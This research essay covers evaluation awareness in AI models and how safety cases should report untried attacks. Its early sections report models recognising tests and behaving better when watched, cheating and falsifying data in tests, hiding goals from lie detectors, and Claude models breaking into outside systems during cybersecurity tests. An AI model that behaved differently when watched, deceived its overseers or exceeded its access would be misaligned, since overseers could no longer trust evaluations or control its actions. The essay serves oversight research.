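*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether conversations came from tests or from real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. The paper treats these scores as an upper limit on recognition, because a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to notice one unprompted.

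Testers more often count the times a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, which gives a lower limit on how many tests it recognises. This count can move in the opposite direction from the number of tests a model identifies when asked afterwards. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the AI Security Institute's figures for two successive Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the share they mentioned without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Counting only the spontaneous mentions would have suggested that the newer model noticed fewer tests.

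Spontaneous mentions are nevertheless common in the latest models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found them in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra and 27.7% of samples from GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. The rate for GPT-6 Astra rose to 50.6% when it reasoned for as long as possible.

These rates make Redwood's guess of 2 look reasonable. Suppose that a test would catch 95% of schemers that didn't recognise it, that 41% would recognise it and behave well, and that it wrongly stops 10% of other models. The factor falls from 18 to $0.90/(1 - 0.95 \times 0.59)$, or about 2. This calculation assumes that a schemer recognises either the whole test or none of it. If a schemer had an independent 41% chance of recognising each of ten different scenarios, it would almost never recognise them all. But scenarios by the same designers often share the same giveaways, and a cautious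 schemer might behave well whenever it couldn't rule out a test. Such a schemer would also behave well in much of its ordinary use, but that wouldn't show how it would behave once it was sure it wasn't being tested.

In Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra never falsified data when it recognised the test, it would have to have recognised it in about 99.5% of runs for its rate in the rest to be as high as Sol's. Such a high share is possible because all 10,000 runs used the same basic task, and a model that recognises it once may recognise it nearly every time. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates weren't substantial evidence either way about whether Astra was aligned.

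Anthropic had used similar reasoning about Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted. It withheld the full results of a set of tests because the model had often said it was being tested. The tests were all variants of three stories, so Anthropic expected that the model usually recognised them even when it didn't say so. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue any alignment assessment for a similar reason.

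### Whether recognition changes what a model does

Recognition spoils a test only if the model then behaves differently. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models state that they are being tested, it has little effect on their behaviour. This is a good reply to Redwood for the openly available models that Knecht and colleagues studied, but it may not hold for newer ones. When peralice added a line to a tempting task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This result is tentative and comes from one task, but it suggests that a recognisable test could understate Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five.

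Anthropic has published a measure that seems closer to what readers need. During each audit, an automated investigator examines the model's internals and judges whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. It judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. However, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic reports hardly anything about how, or how much, the choices changed. Without this information, readers can't use the 43% to correct the audit's other results.

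More realistic tests would help with all of these problems. Invented scenarios tend to contain inconsistencies that a model can notice, so *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts from real coding sessions and lets an automated auditor continue them. OpenAI similarly took 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks and asked Astra and Sol to take the next turn. When another model had to pick the original from a pair, it chose Astra's version 42.6% of the time, where a perfect imitation would score 50%. Astra had 34 serious flags for misbehaviour and Sol had 73. Astra mentioned being tested more often, in 9.6% of cases against Sol's 2.8%, but when OpenAI left out every task where either model had mentioned it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Astra could still have recognised some tests without saying so, which could explain part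 of the difference, though these tasks contained fewer signs of a test than an invented scenario would.

### Evidence from internals and from weaker models

Reading a model's internal activity might reveal deceit, or recognition of a test, that the model doesn't mention. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple statistical method applied to internal activity could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models studied. But test prompts differ from real ones in many ways, so the method might succeed even if the model hadn't noticed the test.

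Donnelly and colleagues therefore planted the recognition itself. They trained an openly available model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The sign appeared in almost all its answers to standard exam questions and in about 15% of ordinary chats. They then tried three families of methods for reading a model's internals, all built without knowledge of the sign. None could reliably predict when the sign would appear, though the model was mostly responding to obvious cues. This doesn't rule out better methods, which can now be tested on the same model.

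Methods for detecting lies have done better in some cases. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested one on eight planted models that lied about their hidden goals, with the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers. It caught 6% of one model's lies and between 13% and 99% of the others'. An honest answer is therefore about 98 times as likely as a lie to go unflagged for the model whose lies were easiest to catch, but only 1.05 times as likely for the hardest. A developer can't know in advance which of these a new model resembles.

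Another reply is to test weaker models. Redwood accepts that the first schemers might be careless and easy to catch, so years of tests on less capable models could provide evidence that this kind of training doesn't produce schemers. If an older model had a 20% chance of being a schemer, and tests that would catch a schemer 80% of the time found nothing, that chance would fall to about 5%. If its successor would inherit any scheming and had a further 5% chance of developing it because of its greater abilities, the successor's chance of scheming would be about 10%. More tests of the older model could remove most of the inherited risk, but they wouldn't reduce the risk from the successor's greater abilities.

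Redwood finds it easier to argue that a model is too weak to do serious harm even if it is scheming. METR relied mainly on limited capabilities when it reviewed Anthropic's models in October 2026, but developers can't keep using that argument as their models become more capable.

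## How a safety case should report what was tried and what was not

Suppose a safety case claims that users cannot get a chatbot to help them make a biological weapon, and the evidence is that a red team tried for 400 hours and failed. The claim also depends on the assumption that the team would have succeeded if a method existed. Authors can easily leave this assumption out, because "we found nothing" sounds like "there is nothing there", but it is usually the weakest part of the argument.

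The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that red teams often miss flaws, especially when they have little access or money. Even a very large search can miss something. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan relied on an AI agent's search, which overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the missing set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth incident that a more careful reading of the first 141,000 would not have revealed.

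Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. Finding all four again is a useful check on how well the search detects incidents, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still catch all four 5% of the time. The four may also be unusually easy to find, since Anthropic had already found them once.

### Defeaters and the doubt that remains

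Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a stricter way to write safety cases in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), after seeing the usual kind work poorly for systems based on machine learning. An author still breaks a main claim into smaller claims and supports those with evidence, but each step should be deductively valid, so that a claim must be true if everything beneath it is true. The missing statement about the red team, "this team would have found any method that exists", therefore has to appear in the case as what *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) calls a side claim. Other people can then see how strong the statement is and ask for evidence.

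Authors and reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types, which would look like this for the chatbot:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a working jailbreak that somebody posts online.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The grader may have marked harmful answers as harmless.
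- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the inference. The team may have reported its failure accurately but had little chance of succeeding.

An untried attack class is an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the safety claim. Spending more hours on the classes already tried won't remove it. Whoever writes the safety case must either refute each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the support for the claim, the search for objections and the residual doubts separately, rather than reducing confidence to one number.

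In Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, the method is applied to part of a case about cyberattacks, with numbers added. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to be true. If component $i$ carries doubt $d_i$, there are two ways to combine the doubts:

$$P \ge 1 - \sum_i d_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad P = \prod_i (1-d_i).$$

The sum gives a minimum that holds however the doubts are related, while the product assumes they are independent. With 95% confidence in every component, overall confidence is at least 65% using the sum and 70% using the product. To reach 95% overall, Barrett and colleagues needed 99.3% confidence in each component by either method, and they expect a complete case to be even harder.

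A single failed red-team campaign is very unlikely to justify 99.3% confidence that a system has no weakness. If the initial probability of a weakness is 30%, a failed campaign would reduce it to 0.7% only if the campaign had a 98.4% chance of finding an existing weakness. The best auditing tools in *AuditBench* found the planted behaviour in 58% of runs.

### What the published templates do about untested attacks

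A 2024 template from the UK's AI Security Institute and its collaborators uses an inability argument, in which jailbreaks are irrelevant because the model could do no serious harm even without safeguards. As Barrett and colleagues quote the template, the claim that deployment poses no unacceptable cyber risk depends on the model not helping attackers with conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting and posing no risk of novel ones.

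That moves the uncertainty from the safeguards to the tests of ability. Testers who can't get a model to complete a task may have given it the wrong tools or instructions. The claim about novel cyberattacks also covers attacks nobody has thought of, so no list of tests could establish it.

A claim of no risk at all is very hard to support. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer might do better with a weaker claim, for example that cyber misuse has no more than a stated probability of causing more than a stated amount of damage. They also separate the probability inside the claim from confidence in the argument for it, much as a forecast of sunshine is separate from the forecaster's record of being right 95% of the time. If a 1% risk estimate has a one in five chance of being badly wrong, readers can't treat the risk as 1%.

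The 2025 sketch by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving covers an AI researcher that is capable of harm and might sabotage its employer's work. Developers would train it through debates in which another AI system points out flaws in its answers. The argument needs four claims: that the model has become good at debating, that good debating implies it is mostly honest, that it will stay about as honest in use, and that its job can tolerate some errors. Untested situations are still a problem because training may never have covered them. Developers would deal with this partly by continuing to train the model while it works and partly by keeping it away from jobs where one lie would be disastrous.

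That is a sensible response to untested situations, but it depends on unfinished research. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also lists this sketch among the work on alignment safety cases, none of which had been formally peer reviewed, so few people have tried hard to find flaws in the templates themselves.

Two papers from the summer of 2026 focus on keeping a safety case up to date. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) covers groups of AI agents and the rules they operate under. Its template has places for the hazard, claims, evidence, defeaters and monitoring duties. A rule can be certified only if harmful outcomes in the tests stay below stated limits, and any change to the model, prompt, resources or rule requires new tests. A new deployment can reuse the test procedure but needs its own numbers.

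*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each doubt, with the reason for raising it, how serious it could be, and the assumptions behind the judgement. Anyone who dismisses a doubt must also record why, so that a reviewer can check the reasoning and reopen the question if an assumption stops being true. This would suit refuted attacks particularly well, because a reader learns very little from "two reported jailbreaks proved invalid" without the reason.

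Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is closer to a complete safety case for real models. It claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. One of its four supporting claims relies on the company's alignment assessment, inferring that such misalignment is probably absent because the assessment didn't find it. A separate claim, that "threat modeling is sufficient", concerns whether Anthropic considered the right dangers. The report also lists four limitations, including that models may have stronger hidden capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes. These are residual doubts, although the report doesn't call them that. It also includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, which is hardly an independent critic. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company look for defeaters.

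### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR provided outside criticism of this kind in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

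The doubt about detection matters more than the agreement. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic's methods would produce a verdict of "low" 95% of the time if the risk were low, and 70% of the time if it were higher. That verdict would then be only 1.4 times as likely if the risk were low, so someone who saw a 20% chance of higher risk would lower it to 16%.

The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted their review or stopped its publication but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

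In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. It disagreed mainly about how well the alignment tests could detect misalignment when the model might recognise that it was being tested. METR still accepted that the risk was very low, partly because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence against frequent, obvious sabotage but much weaker evidence against rare or well-hidden sabotage.

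In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It was persuaded by later evaluations and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. One of METR's complaints was that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", a smaller case of the same mistake as treating an untried attack as a failed one.

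In the most recent review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Someone who heard only that METR had agreed with Anthropic each time would be much too reassured. An independent reviewer can accept a conclusion for reasons that aren't in the safety case, which doesn't make the case any better. Reviewers should therefore say, as METR did in May, whether they would have reached the same conclusion from the case alone.

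### An illustrative entry

The following entry is an illustration, and its model, tests and numbers are all invented. The last column gives the source that supports including each field. The entry draws on CIRG's request that AI companies publish what they tried and how much effort it took.

| Field | Illustrative entry | Support for the field |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No universal jailbreak gets detailed answers to a fixed list of 20 forbidden questions from an ordinary account | Barrett and colleagues, on stating exactly what the case claims |
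| Attack classes tried | Role-play, disguised wording, long conversations, automated prompt search | CIRG |
| Effort | One campaign of 400 person-hours and $20,000 of computing | CIRG |
| Attackers' skill and access | Eight people, five of whom had broken a similar model; no access to the model's internals | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on how team make-up, attack rounds and tools affect results |
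| Measured detection power | Similar campaigns broke 12 of 20 test copies with planted weaknesses | Kaur, on testing a procedure against models known to be unsafe |
| Flawed attacks | Two: one produced detailed but false answers, and the other worked only on an outdated filter; a second reviewer confirmed both findings | *Defeater Cards*, on recording why someone dismissed a doubt |
| Classes not tried | Images, audio, and further training of the model by customers | *Assurance 2.0*, on searching systematically for defeaters |
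| Events that reopen the case | Any change to the model, prompt or filters; a universal jailbreak of a related model; a new attack class | *Institutional Red-Teaming* for changes to the system; *Defeater Cards* for changed assumptions |

A reader can do a rough calculation with this entry. Published defences have a poor record, so suppose that before the campaign there was a 40% chance that one of the tried classes could break the system, a 20% chance that only an untried class could, and a 40% chance that neither could. The campaign had a 60% chance of finding a weakness within its reach, so its failure reduces the first figure to $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$. The probability that the system is breakable becomes

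$$\frac{0.16 + 0.20}{0.16 + 0.20 + 0.40} = 0.47.$$

If the entry had omitted the untried classes, a reader might have assumed that the campaign could have reached the whole 60% and arrived at 37.5%. If it had omitted the detection power as well, the reader would have known only that eight people had tried for 400 hours and failed, which is too little to judge how much that failure should change confidence in the system's safety.

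Even the measured detection power is uncertain. Breaking 12 of 20 copies is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 81%, so the answer could be between 41% and 53%, or outside that range if natural weaknesses are harder or easier to find than planted ones. But every figure in the range is too high to rely on this campaign alone when a failure could be catastrophic.

### What to do about the classes nobody tried

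An assessor can make a numerical allowance for the untried classes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a similar method, in which assessors identify defeaters and convert them into an amount of added doubt. In the example, the untried classes account for 26 of the 47 percentage points. That figure follows from the assumed 20%, and nobody has data to support it.

The allowance is more useful if the assessor works backwards from a decision. Suppose the company will release the model only if the total doubt is below 10%. Even if perfect tests ruled out every tried class, some doubt would remain, and it would be below 10% only if the original allowance for untried classes was under 4.4%. Judging whether 4.4% is too low is much easier than choosing the right number. It is surely too low when a text-only red team attacks a chatbot that also accepts images and audio.

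An expiry date on a safety case deals with attacks that people have yet to invent, but does nothing about an attack that somebody already has. METR (2026) argued in a June progress report that assessing a whole company periodically is much more promising for misalignment than assessing one model when it is released. Suppose a new kind of attack that breaks the system appears on average once every 18 months. The chance that one appears is then about 15% in three months and 49% in a year. Renewing the safety case every three months doesn't change the chance over the year, so an expiry date helps only if each renewal requires a new search for attacks.

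Short expiry dates also require fast reviewers. Anthropic's August report covered models up to 15 July, and METR's two reviews of it came out about 14 and 16 weeks later. With a three-month expiry date, the case would have lapsed before either review appeared.

Several layers of protection can keep an untried attack from causing harm. If the attack has a 20% chance of getting past each of two independent safeguards, it has a 4% chance of getting past both. Arguments can be combined in the same way. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several diverse arguments for one claim might avoid the severe requirements they found in their seven-part chain. For example, two independent arguments that each justify 80% confidence would together justify 96%.

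It is hard to know whether layers of safeguards are independent. If two safeguards each fail against 20% of attacks and their failures are independent, 4% of attacks get past both. If an attack that defeats the first has an even chance of defeating the second, that figure rises to 10%. The same problem affects the claim in Anthropic's report that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated", because a model with stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes might both pass the alignment assessment and evade the monitoring. It also affects cryptographic hybrids when one quantum computer could break both parts.

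Limiting deployment reduces the damage if the safety case is wrong. If one user in 10,000 would find a working attack within a year, a release to a thousand approved users has about a 10% chance of producing one, while a release to a million people would almost certainly produce one. Approved users are also less likely to misuse what they find. But everyone else has to do without the model, including the many people who would have used it harmlessly.

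Limits on a model's use have to match the danger. Anthropic's report treats catastrophic harm from misalignment as less likely to come from outside use than from use inside the company. Keeping the model from customers would do little to reduce the internal risk, so the company would have to restrict what the copies it uses itself can access and change.

For a very severe harm, limits on deployment are the best of these options because they don't require anyone to guess the probability of an unknown attack. Independent layers are the next best if testers have checked that they don't fail together. An expiry date takes little effort to add and is worth having in any case. The numerical allowance is mainly useful for checking whether a proposed release depends on an implausible assumption.

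### False precision, cost and help for attackers

Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put numbers on confidence, but thought that trying improved the safety case. They experimented with using language models as a panel of experts who estimate probabilities and revise them. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but they are still guesses. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour, and that some recorded defeaters inflate confidence. For example, a company could fill a long table with doubts that it knows it can dismiss.

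This is a good reason to distrust a single figure at the top of a safety case, but a weaker reason to leave out the measurements beneath it. "Twelve of 20" is a count, and readers who disagree with the assumptions in the calculation above can substitute their own. Calculations are also more trustworthy when they count against a release, because if the doubt is too high even on assumptions that favour the company, the exact number makes little difference to the decision.

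Measuring detection power with 20 test copies and a full campaign against each would take 8,000 person-hours, 20 times as much work as the campaign it checks. Few companies would do this for a model they expect to replace within months. They could instead use an automated attacker, which would make the figure less reliable for human attackers, or use one figure for several similar models, which would make it less reliable for later models. Barrett and colleagues would start with the defeaters that could affect the conclusion most, considering how likely each is to be right and how much work it would take to resolve.

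The most serious objection to listing untried classes of attack is that the list also gives attackers suggestions. Listing broad classes such as images and audio would help them very little, because anyone who wants to attack the model will think of those. However, the public version should leave out any specific weakness that the company suspects but hasn't fixed. The company can give the full entry to an independent reviewer and publish the rest of the list.

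But private review works only if outsiders have good reason to trust the reviewer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's reports suggest it isn't merely a friendly reviewer, but they don't address the objections about staffing and authority.

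Companies may also remove far more than safety requires. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated purpose was to keep confidential information from other AI developers, not from attackers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A safety case could do the same for sensitive attack classes, so readers would at least know that something was missing and why.

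Cotra (2026), who works at METR, would go further. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that companies' current claims are too imprecise to verify, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Outsiders could then judge the evidence and find out which evaluators are competent. This is a fair criticism of a safety case that consists mostly of verdicts, but an entry like the one above is mostly evidence. What it mainly adds to published test results is the row for what nobody tried, which data from completed tests would not supply.
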